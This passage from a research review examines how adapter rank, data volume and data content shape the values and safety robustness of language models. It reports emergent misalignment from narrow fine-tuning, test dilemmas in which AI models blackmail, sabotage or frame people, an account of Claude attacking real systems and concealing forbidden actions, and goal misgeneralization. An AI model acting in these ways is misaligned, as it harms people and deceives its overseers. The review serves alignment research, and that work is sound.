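W′ = W + s · BA

If W is an m × n matrix, then B is m × r and A is r × n, where r is the adapter's rank. The scaling constant s is fixed. The adapter has r(m + n) parameters. For a 5,000 × 5,000 matrix, that is 10,000 parameters at rank 1 and 320,000 at rank 32, compared with 25 million in the matrix itself. A rank-1 adapter can only add a single fixed direction to the output, in proportion to how strongly the input matches one pattern.

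A rank-1 adapter can be enough to change a model's conduct broadly. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner and colleagues used one to produce emergent misalignment. Rao and colleagues repeated this with their 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, and misalignment rose steeply, as it also did with rank-32 adapters throughout the model. Turner's group had also described a sharp transition during training, but Rao's group found that such transitions inside the adapter didn't consistently coincide with changes in behaviour.

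An adapter this small can't have memorized its training data. As noted earlier, Tan and colleagues estimate that adapters store about 2 bits per parameter. A single rank-1 adapter on the matrix described above could therefore hold about 20,000 bits, or roughly 3 bits for each of the 6,000 answers. It must have learned something that the answers have in common. The model could presumably already give reckless advice, and the adapter only had to make such advice more likely.

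### When more trainable parameters teach a narrower lesson

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) varied the number of trainable parameters while keeping the data fixed. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the 6,000 insecure-code examples from Betley's group, putting adapters on every layer and training a separate model at each of four adapter ranks. They then asked each model eight questions unrelated to code and counted the answers that were coherent and misaligned. The parameter counts below are calculated from the model's published dimensions.

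| What training could change | Trainable parameters | Parameters per example | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapters | 8 million | 1,400 | 10.4% |
| Rank-8 adapters | 67 million | 11,000 | 7.4% |
| Rank-32 adapters | 268 million | 45,000 | 5.1% |
| Rank-64 adapters | 537 million | 89,000 | 1.3% |
| The whole model | 32 billion | 5.4 million | 0.3% |

The last row averages four training runs, in which rank-32 adapters averaged 3.4%. The other rows come from one run each.

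Drake and Eberstadt attribute the trend to how many kinds of change each method can make. The pretrained model already contains a general direction for misaligned behaviour. If training can make only a few kinds of change, the easiest way to produce insecure code is to strengthen that direction, which also affects answers about everything else. With more freedom, training can create a separate mechanism for insecure code alone. In support of this, the weight changes made by rank-32 adapters lined up with the misalignment direction 3.7 times as much as expected by chance, compared with 1.4 times for full fine-tuning. But the difference disappeared when the researchers derived the direction from other data.

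Limited storage can't explain the result, because even the rank-1 adapters, spread over every layer, could hold about 17 million bits, and the earlier estimate for 6,000 conversations was only about 3 million. So "capacity" here has to mean the freedom to change the network in many different ways at once.

The trend also held only in a narrow range of conditions. It didn't appear in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the model, where misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. At the lowest learning rate, the rank-1 adapter learned nothing. Full fine-tuning left the 32-billion-parameter model free to learn a narrow lesson, but training it this way on openly harmful medical advice still made about 22% of its answers misaligned.

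The rank-64 adapters also fitted the training data more closely than the rank-1 adapters, so the researchers attribute the trend to how far training went and not to rank alone. This explanation is hard to reconcile with Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that misalignment mostly appears after a model has learned the task. Full fine-tuning also complicates the explanation, since it fitted the data less closely than the adapters and still produced almost no misalignment.

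If the pattern held for good values, the best setup might be a large model with few trainable parameters. The large model would already have a well-developed concept of honesty, and the small adapter could do little except use it. Nobody appears to have tested this.

### How early the data set a model's expressed values

The number of examples matters less if a model learns its values from the first few thousand. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the values of four models with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters through post-training. They asked each checkpoint 550 questions on 11 topics, for example whether a country should stop immigration. A language model then judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral.

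The researchers fine-tuned each model on one of two popular datasets, neither built to teach values. WildChat contains real conversations between people and an older OpenAI model that often declined to take sides, and about 72% of its relevant answers are neutral. Alpaca contains synthetic instructions and answers, and 67% of its relevant answers are supportive. The models' answers shifted toward the most common stance in their training data. On immigration, WildChat raised the neutral share of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's answers by 38 percentage points, and the shift was essentially complete after 9% of training. Alpaca left the neutral share almost unchanged and raised the supportive share by 15 points. The datasets also differ in size, but size alone wouldn't explain why each model came to resemble its own data.

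The next stage was preference training on pairs of better and worse answers. Bhatia and colleagues report little change with two standard datasets, although some shifts were sizable. One method raised support on climate change by 27 points, but most shifts were smaller. The researchers think this is because the better and worse answers in ordinary preference data usually differ in style or length and express much the same values.

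To test this explanation, the researchers generated 9,453 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair supporting a position and the other opposing it. Direct preference optimization, a common training method, raised the model's support for immigration by 53 points when the supportive answers were preferred, but moved it only part of the way toward opposition when the opposing answers were preferred. A second method had a modest effect, and a third, which penalizes movement away from the starting model, had almost none. Both the contrast within each pair and the training method therefore mattered a great deal.

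The MATS study *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* found larger changes during preference training, as described earlier. This could be because it measured how models rank 265 values, while the other study measured stances on political topics. It could also be because the values in Olmo 3's better and worse answers differed more. Reinforcement learning, the last stage, changed Olmo 3's ranking least. The MATS researchers suspect this is because it rewarded only answers that a program can check.

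They also tried to trace the changes to the data. Existing attribution methods score each training example by how much it contributed to a behaviour. In one case, Olmo 3 had learned to validate a user's psychotic beliefs. The top-scoring example favoured going along with such a request and the lowest-scoring example favoured refusing one, but the scores don't explain why the model learned to go along rather than refuse.

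The researchers therefore attempted the harder task of predicting value changes before training. For each example, they compared the model's internal activations on the training answer with those on its own natural answer, or on the rejected answer in preference data. They measured how strongly the difference pointed towards each value and averaged the results over the dataset. The resulting rankings generally correlated with the changes after training. For a dataset of buggy code, the activations gave a moderate correlation while a comparison based only on the text failed, so the model's existing associations with the code seem to have mattered.

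Predictions made from a random 1% of a dataset were similar to those made from the whole dataset. This suggests that the signal about values is spread across many examples, though it doesn't show that training on 1% would have the same effect. The researchers call their prediction results somewhat inconclusive and suspect that their approximations were too simple. Some of the correlation may also just reflect a general change in how often the model refuses.

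### More examples can make safety last longer

Some evidence suggests that more training examples help a model keep a value longer, which is a separate matter from how quickly it expresses the value. In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Llama model on between 22,500 and 65,600 safety preference examples. They then fine-tuned each version on ordinary school mathematics problems and tested it on 100 harmful requests. The version trained on the fewest safety examples gave harmful answers to 33% of the requests, and the version trained on the most did so for 15%.

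This is probably more than chance variation in the choice of requests, but it comes from one model and one later dataset. The exact figure is also uncertain, because another table in the same paper gives 11% for the larger set. Tripling the number of examples changes the ratio, but it also adds variety and lengthens the training, either of which could have made the safety training last.

In the rebound experiments of Ji and colleagues, by contrast, more examples of a desired behaviour made models lose it faster during later training. But that training taught the opposite behaviour, whereas the mathematics problems were unrelated to safety. More value training might protect a model's values against unrelated training but not against training that opposes them.

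Perin and colleagues also found that safety accounted for very little of what training had changed. They split the change in each weight matrix into directions, ordered by strength. Adding only the six strongest directions in each matrix to the pretrained model made it almost as safe as the fully trained one. In every version, the mathematics training reduced the strongest directions' share of the total change, and the versions that kept more of that share tended to stay safer.

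This suggested a way to make safety last without new examples. The researchers made those six directions 2.25 times as strong as they were after training. After later fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset, the share of harmful answers was 7%, compared with 52% without the strengthening, and the model was no less helpful. After fine-tuning on the mathematics problems, the share was 0% instead of 11%. The number of examples and the number of parameters were the same in each comparison, so neither alone determines how robust the safety training is.

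### Showing good behaviour and explaining it

The best evidence on what the examples should contain comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the AI company Anthropic tried to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In these tests, an AI with a strong goal gets an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such opportunities 22% of the time.

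Training the model on about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which an AI behaves well in similar dilemmas lowered the rate only to 15%. The researchers then generated new answers to the dilemmas while instructing the model to think about ethics, and removed those instructions before training. The AI behaved equally well in both sets of transcripts, but in the second it usually explained its reasons. Training on the second set lowered the rate to about 3%.

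In a third dataset, the user faced the dilemma instead of the AI, and the AI only gave advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. Claude also rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|---|
| None added | None | 22% |
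| Dilemmas like the test, good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the test, good conduct with reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |
| Ethical advice, without the final rewriting | About 3 million | 19% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the test. It also led to better results on a broader automated assessment of the model's behaviour, so the improvement extended beyond the kind of situation the test measured. Training on the test-like dilemmas had improved test scores but left much other misbehaviour in place.

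In the last row, the same kind of conversation achieved almost nothing without the final rewriting, so the topic alone cannot be credited for the improvement. The rewriting may have improved several things, including the reasons given, the judgement behind them and the consistency between answers. The experiment therefore shows that the quality of the answers was decisive, but not which aspect of quality mattered.

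Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on text other than conversations. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well reduced blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%. Few of the stories resembled the test, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. A story can include a character's reasoning and feelings, which a transcript of good conduct may leave out. The researchers don't know whether those details matter or whether any stories about kind AIs would work as well. The benefit of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

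Some of the values still seemed to belong to a character and not quite to the model. A model trained on the constitution answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what it thinks itself. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse in one dilemma when the AI in the dilemma wasn't named Claude.

Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher, Lindsey (2026), gave a less hopeful account in *Interpretability team priorities update*, a review of his team's work on the inner workings of models. He writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also notes that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The two accounts are compatible, because advice and stories can generalize much better than test-like examples and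 still fail in situations unlike anything in training. Kutasov's group similarly cautions that its tests cover only a limited set of failures. But Lindsey's remark is a general judgement from experience, and he gives no experiment to show which training data generalized badly.

### Extra parameters don't replace varied contexts

Variety seems to help even when it has no obvious connection to the values being taught. Kutasov's group took a set of harmful requests used in reinforcement learning and, without changing the requests, varied the instructions around them and added descriptions of software tools the model never needed. Mixing these versions into training made the model's behaviour in the dilemmas improve somewhat faster. A model that learns to refuse only in plain conversation may not refuse in other settings.

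A controlled experiment on facts suggests why a bigger model might not solve this. Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, trained tiny language models on an artificial language with 100 facts, each linking one token to another. The facts appeared inside ten kinds of background text, which could differ in their statistical patterns, in where the fact appeared, or in both. They controlled how many backgrounds each fact appeared in during training, then tested the fact in the others.

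Every model eventually recalled the facts in familiar backgrounds. In unfamiliar ones, models that had seen each fact in only one or two backgrounds often failed, and for some kinds of background no amount of further training helped. However, facts that appeared in many backgrounds took longer to learn. Moderate variety worked best when training time was short, but more variety was better when there was enough time.

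The main models had four layers and roughly 50,000 parameters, which is more than enough capacity to store 100 facts in fewer than 700 bits. Models with one layer and ten layers gave similar results, so extra capacity didn't make up for a lack of variety over this tenfold range of sizes.

Behnia and colleagues also showed that the network could represent a solution that generalized, but training had failed to find it. They took the layers that translate tokens into internal numbers and back from a model trained on varied text, and put them into a new model. The rest of the new model could then learn facts that carried over to new backgrounds, even from data with little variety. A language model pretrained on examples of honesty in many settings might likewise need less variety in its value training. But this extrapolates far beyond an experiment on 100 pairs of tokens, and unlike a fact,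 which has one right answer in every context, a value may require different conduct in different contexts.

### Does content matter more than the ratio?

Kutasov's results allow the most direct comparison because the model and the test stay the same. Adding reasons to the answers cut misaligned choices from 15% to 3% with about the same number of tokens. Nearly tripling the tokens then cut them from 3% to 1%. The researchers got similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with each dataset trimmed to exactly 8,000 transcripts. For this model, adding reasons reduced misaligned choices more than adding examples per parameter did, although fewer misaligned choices remained by the time the examples were added.

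The evidence from other studies mostly agrees. Bhatia's models adopted the stance of their data within a small fraction of training. Pairs with a clear difference in values shifted the models, while ordinary pairs hardly did. The main evidence that quantity matters comes from Perin's group, which studied how well safety lasts. Most of the studies of content didn't measure this. Good explanations may help values generalize, while larger amounts of training may help them last.

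These findings are weaker evidence about the ratio than about the data. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's parameter count, and Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence on how their methods work at different model sizes. Drake and Eberstadt varied the number of trainable parameters, but they studied a harmful lesson, and the trend appeared in only one of three model sizes.

Adapters would make it affordable to test the effects of rank, number of examples and content together. Researchers could train adapters of several ranks on the same open model, using 1,000 or 10,000 examples of ethical advice, with or without reasons, from one setting or many. If the ratio matters in its own right, a tenfold increase in examples should have about the same effect as a tenfold reduction in rank. If content matters more, training on answers with reasons from many settings should lead to better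 generalization at every rank, even with a tenth of the examples. Fine-tuning each model on unrelated data afterwards would show whether the values that generalize best also last.

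## Would a brain-like learner, with many parameters and little data, have sturdier values?

Perhaps the ratio seems to matter little because no current model has little enough data per parameter to show an effect. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (Gwern Branwen, 2024) proposes training language models the way Branwen thinks brains learn, with an enormous number of parameters and very little data. The essay makes the boldest case that the ratio matters for values, although Branwen labels the idea "unlikely".

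### The catapulting proposal

A human brain has perhaps 100 trillion connections, about a thousand times as many as GPT-3 has parameters, yet a child learns language from a tiny fraction of the text. People also remember much less of what they read than language models do, and they make fewer baffling mistakes. Branwen thinks these facts are related. In his view, ordinary training quickly finds a nearby solution made of stored fragments and statistical shortcuts, which predicts text so well that training never moves the model on to the true underlying rule.

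The parameters would have to move a long way to reach the rule, and Branwen expects a huge model to have more smooth routes there. Heavy regularization, which discourages a model from storing examples, would make the shortcuts hard to keep. A high learning rate would throw the model out of them, which is the "catapulting" of the title. The learning rate would cycle, rising so the model can escape one solution and falling so it can consolidate a new one. The model would seem to be failing for most of training and would generalize only late, as in grokking.

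Finally, Branwen argues that such a model, trained on a lot of moral text, would learn the text's underlying structure, as a "moral adult human" has, and would do the right things for the right reasons. It should therefore keep doing them in situations nobody had planned for. Branwen doesn't think this would solve alignment in general, but calls it a good starting point.

The full-scale model would have more than 10 trillion parameters, possibly more than 100 trillion, and train on roughly 100 million words (about 130 million tokens) of varied, carefully filtered text. At 100 trillion parameters, that is about one token per million parameters, compared with Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model that size could store its training text about a million times over. Because its capacity wouldn't limit memorization, regularization alone would have to prevent it.

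### What is the brain's ratio?

Nobody knows how many parameters a brain has, because a synapse, the connection between two neurons, is not a parameter. A post about human and machine learning on the forum LessWrong reports that in 2021 Beniaguev and colleagues needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to imitate a single cortical neuron. This suggests that counting synapses underestimates the number. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replies that much of a neuron's complexity probably does nothing useful, just as a physicist may need 22 parameters to describe a transistor that serves only as a switch.

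The amount of data is even less certain. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) estimates that a 13-year-old has encountered about 100 million words, but children also see, hear and touch things. The LessWrong post estimates that the retinas send the brain about 2.4 quadrillion bits by the age of 12. That is as much information as about 600 trillion tokens of text, or 15 times a corpus of 40 trillion tokens. The table shows how much the brain's ratio depends on these choices.

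| What counts as data | Tokens per parameter with 16 trillion parameters (cortex only, 1,000 synapses per neuron) | With 100 trillion (one per synapse) | With 100,000 trillion (1,000 per synapse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words (130 million tokens) | 0.000008 | 0.0000013 | 0.0000000013 |
| Signals from the retinas (600 trillion tokens) | 38 | 6 | 0.006 |

The estimates differ by a factor of nearly 30 billion, and Chinchilla's ratio of 20 lies between them. A brain therefore has either extreme spare capacity or an ordinary amount, depending on which estimate is used.

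Branwen rejects the second row because most of what people see is redundant. For example, someone sitting in a room receives nearly the same picture every second. Byrnes has a different reason for doubting that abundant sensory data are central to human intelligence. He estimates that vision supplies over 99% of the sensory data, yet he says people blind from birth, and deafblind people, are about as capable as anyone else except at tasks that directly need the missing sense. Branwen is more cautious, writing that deaf or blind people do much worse at language tasks but often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. This is good evidence that raw sensory bits are a poor measure of what people learn from. It doesn't show that only words count, since blind children still learn by touching things, moving about and seeing how others respond to them.

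Byrnes also doubts that the ratio explains much. He thinks it is wrong to picture the brain as a 100-trillion-parameter language model, though he grants that the picture is coherent. Brains keep learning throughout life and plan with a learned model of the world, and the cortex's circuits look nothing like a transformer's layers. If he is right, copying the brain's ratio without its learning methods may do little to make values sturdier.

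Scaling laws can't settle the question, because they describe how error changes within one family of models. A brain could follow a law of the same form with completely different constants. The unit of data is also a convention. Counting passages of 1,000 tokens instead of single tokens changes every ratio of parameters to data by a factor of 1,000 but leaves the law otherwise the same.

For ordinary language models, though, the law is discouraging. The refitted Chinchilla formula predicts these losses:

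| Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 130 million | 4.42 |
| 100 trillion | 130 million | 4.07 |
| 100 million | 2 billion | 3.44 |

With so little text, 100,000 times as many parameters hardly help, and a model a millionth the size does better with 15 times the data. These estimates extrapolate the scaling law far beyond the training runs it was fitted to, and the law assumes ordinary training. But for catapulting to help, it would have to change the scaling law, and Branwen hopes to show that it does.

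### The law of robustness

The main theoretical reason to expect something from extra parameters is a theorem. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked how large a model must be to fit its training data smoothly. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, which is the most that the output can change when the input changes by one unit. A low constant means that no tiny change to an input can have a large effect. For n examples with d dimensions each and a model with p parameters, they proved that, up to constant and logarithmic factors,

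Lipschitz constant ≥ (ε/σ) · √(nd/p)

Here σ² is the noise, the part of the answers that the inputs don't determine, and ε is how far the model's training error falls below σ². Fitting n examples takes about n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about d times as many. Quadrupling the number of parameters halves the lowest possible constant.

The proof depends on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions. Under isoperimetry, a smooth function has nearly the same value for almost all inputs, so it is unlikely to match a set of noisy labels. For one function with Lipschitz constant L, the probability of a match is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions, so one of them is likely to fit the labels only if p is at least about nd/L².

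Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with experiments on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. They assumed an effective dimension between 15 and 150, for which the law requires about 1 million to 10 million parameters. In earlier work by others, networks had become robust at about 0.2 million to 3 million parameters. For the 14 million images of ImageNet, the same reasoning gives at least 10 billion to 100 billion parameters, about a hundred times more than robustly trained networks had at the time. They call this comparison "highly speculative".

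Branwen takes the ImageNet estimate as a sign that language models are also far too small. The theorem gives this limited support, because it shows that a small model can't fit noisy data smoothly but doesn't show that training will make a large model smooth. It also applies only to models whose training error is below the noise level. A language model that reads trillions of tokens once can't store most of them, so its training error stays above that level and the theorem sets no minimum size for it.

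Fine-tuning for many passes over a small dataset can reach that regime, but current models are probably large enough for it already. A dataset of 6,000 examples would require only about 600 million parameters, even if text had an effective dimension of 100,000.

Smoothness is also different from having good values. A hospital's AI system should act very differently on "the patient agreed to the operation" and "the patient never agreed to the operation", even though the sentences are almost the same. A model that flatters every user may respond very smoothly. Smoothness might help a model keep acting on its values despite odd wording or a planted phrase, which is one part of value robustness, but it would do this equally well for bad values. It also concerns changes to the input, so it doesn't protect values against later training, which changes the parameters.

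Branwen's plan to shrink the model after training, so that it takes less compute to run, faces a further difficulty. Bubeck and Sellke proved that training a small network to copy a large trained one hardly helps the small one avoid the limit set by the law of robustness. Branwen suggests that a small network might still be robust if it had found the right rule, but the law would not explain that robustness.

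### Do high learning rates push a model past its shortcuts?

Some experimental evidence supports one part of the proposal. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers on data with shortcuts, such as digits whose colour usually indicates the correct answer. Networks trained with higher learning rates relied less on the shortcut and more on the intended feature. This held for several kinds of network, until the learning rate was so high that training failed.

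Barsbey and colleagues attribute this to the exceptions, the examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. High learning rates make a network confident early, while it still follows the shortcut. If there are two possible answers and the network's scores for them differ by k, the loss is log(1 + e^k) on an example it gets wrong and log(1 + e^(−k)) on one it gets right. When 2.5% of the examples are exceptions, as in two of the datasets, they account for about 10% of the total loss at k = 1 and 95% at k = 5. The confident mistakes then dominate training and disrupt whatever part of the network computes the shortcut. The researchers liken this to the "catapult mechanism" of earlier work.

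This is close to what Branwen describes, in networks of ordinary size. But it only happens if the data contain exceptions to the network's shortcut. Without exceptions, no part of the loss pushes the network away from the shortcut, whatever the learning rate.

Another of Branwen's predictions has fared worse. Branwen suggests testing whether long training with an unusual learning-rate schedule makes even a small image classifier robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024) had reported a similar effect, in which networks became robust if training continued long after they had learned the task.

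Van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog (2026), in *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking*, reproduced the effect and found that most of it came from a weak test. The attack that Humayun's group used follows the gradient of the network's error to find a change to the input that increases the error. After very long training with a common loss function, the network's scores become so large that rounding errors make this gradient useless, so the attack fails even though the network is still easy to fool. Under stronger attacks, networks trained on a standard set of colour photographs had practically no robustness left.

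Some robustness remained in small networks trained on handwritten digits, but only where training had been unstable. Van den Beemt and colleagues suggest that even stronger attacks might remove it, or that sudden jumps in the loss may have switched off neurons and left an effectively smaller, more robust network. The second explanation would fit Branwen's idea of useful disruption, but not the idea that more parameters help. None of these experiments used Branwen's learning-rate cycles, so they don't refute the proposal. They show how easily a weak attack can make a model look robust. The same could happen in a test of values.

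### Better generalization and intended generalization

Even if catapulting produces a learner that generalizes much better than current models, the learner might still generalize a value other than the one its developers intended.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an AI agent's skill can generalize when its goal does not. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game, and rewarded it for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin after training, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the same experiment to explain how an AI system can draw the wrong lesson from its training.

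A better learner would not have solved this problem. The training examples fitted both "reach the coin" and "go right", just as the requests for forged passports fitted more than one rule. A learner that is good at finding simple underlying rules might well choose "go right" more reliably and follow it through harder levels than the original agent could manage.

Better data did help. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent learned to find them anywhere. In both cases, the developers had to know which two rules the data needed to separate.

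The distinction also has a formal version in learning theory, which can guarantee that a model that does well on its training examples will do well on new ones, but only if the new examples are of the same kind and success is measured the same way. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) point out in *Alignment via Generalization* that a model can therefore learn perfectly and still miss something its developers want. Their example is a car that learns by imitating human drivers. Many people roll slowly through stop signs, so a car that imitates them accurately will do the same.

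Moral text raises a similar problem. It records what people say about right and wrong, and some of that is hypocritical or meant to win admiration. The rule that best explains such text may be about what people praise. A model could learn that rule thoroughly and use it to predict approval, without being disposed to act well when nobody would find out.

Ordinary pretrained models already seem to know a good deal about morality. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) had such models label moral judgements without human labels, using a method that looks for mutually consistent answers. Fine-tuning on these labels worked at least as well as fine-tuning on human labels. Catapulting would mainly have to add a stable tendency to act on this knowledge, and the essay doesn't explain where that tendency would come from.

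### What people have besides a low ratio

When a learner has little data, more rules fit what it has seen, so its built-in biases have more influence on which rule it learns. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) argues that when language models are trained on a realistic amount of text for a child, their architecture, training algorithm and initial parameters dominate the result. Human biases come from evolution and include drives such as hunger, pain, curiosity and sensitivity to other people. A network with the brain's ratio of parameters to data but none of these drives could learn quite different values than a person would from the same moral text.

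According to the LessWrong post, Byrnes doubts that innate drives explain much of why people learn from so little data. But these drives could matter more for what people come to care about than for how fast people learn.

Natural selection also didn't give people the goal it selected for. Langosco and colleagues note that it favoured those who left more descendants, yet people tend to care more about food or love than about maximizing their number of children. The brain may be a model to copy because it generalizes well, but it pursues something other than its training objective.

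People also differ greatly in their values. A nurse and a murderer have roughly the same number of synapses and have heard similar amounts of speech, so the ratio can't explain the difference. Many people also hold conflicting values or abandon their values under pressure. Branwen's comparison is with a moral adult, which already assumes that something other than the ratio went well. Branwen also notes that children say and do cruel things on the way to adulthood. If a catapulted model went through similar stages, its developers would need a way to tell whether it had finished them.

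### An experiment on values

Branwen proposes starting with arithmetic. Researchers would select the hardest 0.1% of problems and look for a training schedule that makes error on them fall faster as models grow, even if the models do worse on easy problems. They would then look inside the trained model for a genuine algorithm. A second test would use image collections designed to confuse classifiers, and a third adversarial examples. All three tests measure ability or resistance to small changes in the input.

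Nobody appears to have tested the full proposal, or a smaller version that measures values. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* comes fairly close, because it studies social bias in models trained on child-sized amounts of text, but those models are small and trained with little compute. Other recent experiments with fixed data, such as *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), find that larger models need stronger weight decay, but they don't measure values.

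Training a 100-trillion-parameter model for one pass over 130 million tokens would take about 7.8 × 10^22 operations, roughly an eighth of what Chinchilla required, so computation is not the main obstacle. But the parameters alone would fill 200 terabytes of memory at two bytes each, and the method might need many passes. A pilot could train models with 100 million to 10 billion parameters on the same small corpus, with and without the high learning rates and heavy regularization.

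The pilot could test both claims using an idea from Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, who suggest holding back whole requirements as well as individual examples. Researchers might write 100 requirements for good conduct, such as admitting mistakes or keeping confidences, and train every model on examples of 80 of them. If the larger, catapulted models did better only on new examples of those 80, they would generalize better in the ordinary sense. If they also met more of the other 20, that would be evidence that they had learned something closer to what the developers intended.

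## What do sparse models, repeated data and distillation imply for value robustness?

Some developers are already moving towards more parameters per token because they are running short of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* cites estimates that each year the supply of web text grows by about 3%, while the computation spent on pretraining quadruples. Developers can respond by repeating data. They have also turned to sparse models, small models that learn from large ones, and much longer reinforcement learning. Each of these changes the ratio of parameters to data or makes it harder to define.

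The studies of repeated data and sparse models measured prediction error, so drawing any conclusion about values from them requires extrapolation. Researchers have measured some values directly in studies of distillation and reinforcement learning.

### Repeating a small corpus

When training data is repeated, the number of tokens processed per parameter is higher than the number of unique tokens per parameter. A model with 1.4 billion parameters trained for eight passes over 200 million tokens processes 1.1 tokens per parameter, but only 0.14 unique tokens per parameter. For Chinchilla, both figures were about 20.

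This was the largest model that Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained for *Pre-training under infinite compute*, which asks how low the loss can go with 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on computation. With ordinary settings, adding passes or parameters eventually made the loss worse, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than one with 600 million. Much stronger weight decay solved the problem. The best value for the largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual 0.1. Once the group tuned weight decay, learning rate and the number of passes for each size, larger models were always better:

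loss ≈ 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

Here N is in billions of parameters. An infinitely large model would reach a loss of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best model without the extra weight decay.

Kim and colleagues lowered the loss further by ensembling, which means training several models separately on the same text and averaging their predictions. A single model with 300 million parameters reached a loss of 3.57, while by extrapolation a large enough ensemble of them would reach 3.34 or lower. The models that worked best in a large ensemble were more overfitted than the best single model. Kim and colleagues point to a theory that a single network tends to learn only one of several features that could explain the data, while separately trained networks learn different ones by chance.

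If values behave this way, separate training runs might learn different rules from the same requests for forged passports. The ensemble members would disagree about the refugee or the novelist, and developers could use that disagreement to find cases the data didn't settle. But the runs might all learn the same simple, wrong rule.

Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, so the group distilled eight models into one. They generated text with the ensemble and trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of this text and the original data. The student was an eighth of the ensemble's size but kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the best single model. Even a single 300-million-parameter teacher produced a student of the same size that outperformed it. All these 300-million-parameter models learned from the same 200 million human-written tokens, so they all had the same ratio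 of parameters to human-written data.

### When the ratio itself raises the loss

In the Chinchilla formula, parameters and data have separate effects. Repetition adds an effect that depends on both. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models with up to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 passes. The simplest version of their law adds a penalty for overfitting to the Chinchilla formula:

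penalty = P · R · N/U

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and P is a constant fitted to the results. For a given number of passes, the penalty is proportional to N/U, the number of parameters per unique token. More accurate versions of the penalty give N and U different exponents, so the ratio is only an approximation. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by about 70%.

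The law's optimum is a larger model trained for fewer passes. For 500 million unique tokens and a compute budget of 2 × 10^19 operations, it gives 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, while the Chinchilla formula gives 700 million parameters and ten passes. When the group trained both, the larger model predicted text better, with a perplexity of 17.7 against 20.4 (lower is better). Developers who follow the law will train models with even more parameters per unique token.

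Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in these recommendations, which they describe in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*. With 100 million unique tokens, the law predicts that the best achievable loss starts to rise once the budget passes roughly 10^19 operations. They attribute this to keeping weight decay the same at every scale and to leaving out ensembles. In their own experiments, the best weight decay grew as

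N^0.40 · (number of passes)^0.66 / U^0.87

so a model four times as large, trained for four times as many passes, needs about 4.3 times as much. With this adjustment and ensembling, loss kept falling as computation grew, to below 3.20 at 10^20 operations. The earlier recipe never did better than 3.35.

Baron and colleagues also point out that making a model larger speeds up overfitting, while adding members to an ensemble usually reduces it. Eight models with 300 million parameters each have as many parameters in total as one model with 2.4 billion. The ratio of parameters to training data is therefore the same in both cases, even though the extra parameters have opposite effects on overfitting.

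### What repetition could do to values

The 1.4-billion-parameter model could store about 5 billion bits, based on Morris and colleagues' estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter. Its 200 million training tokens contain perhaps 0.2 to 0.6 billion bits, so unlike an ordinary pretrained model, it could memorize its whole corpus.

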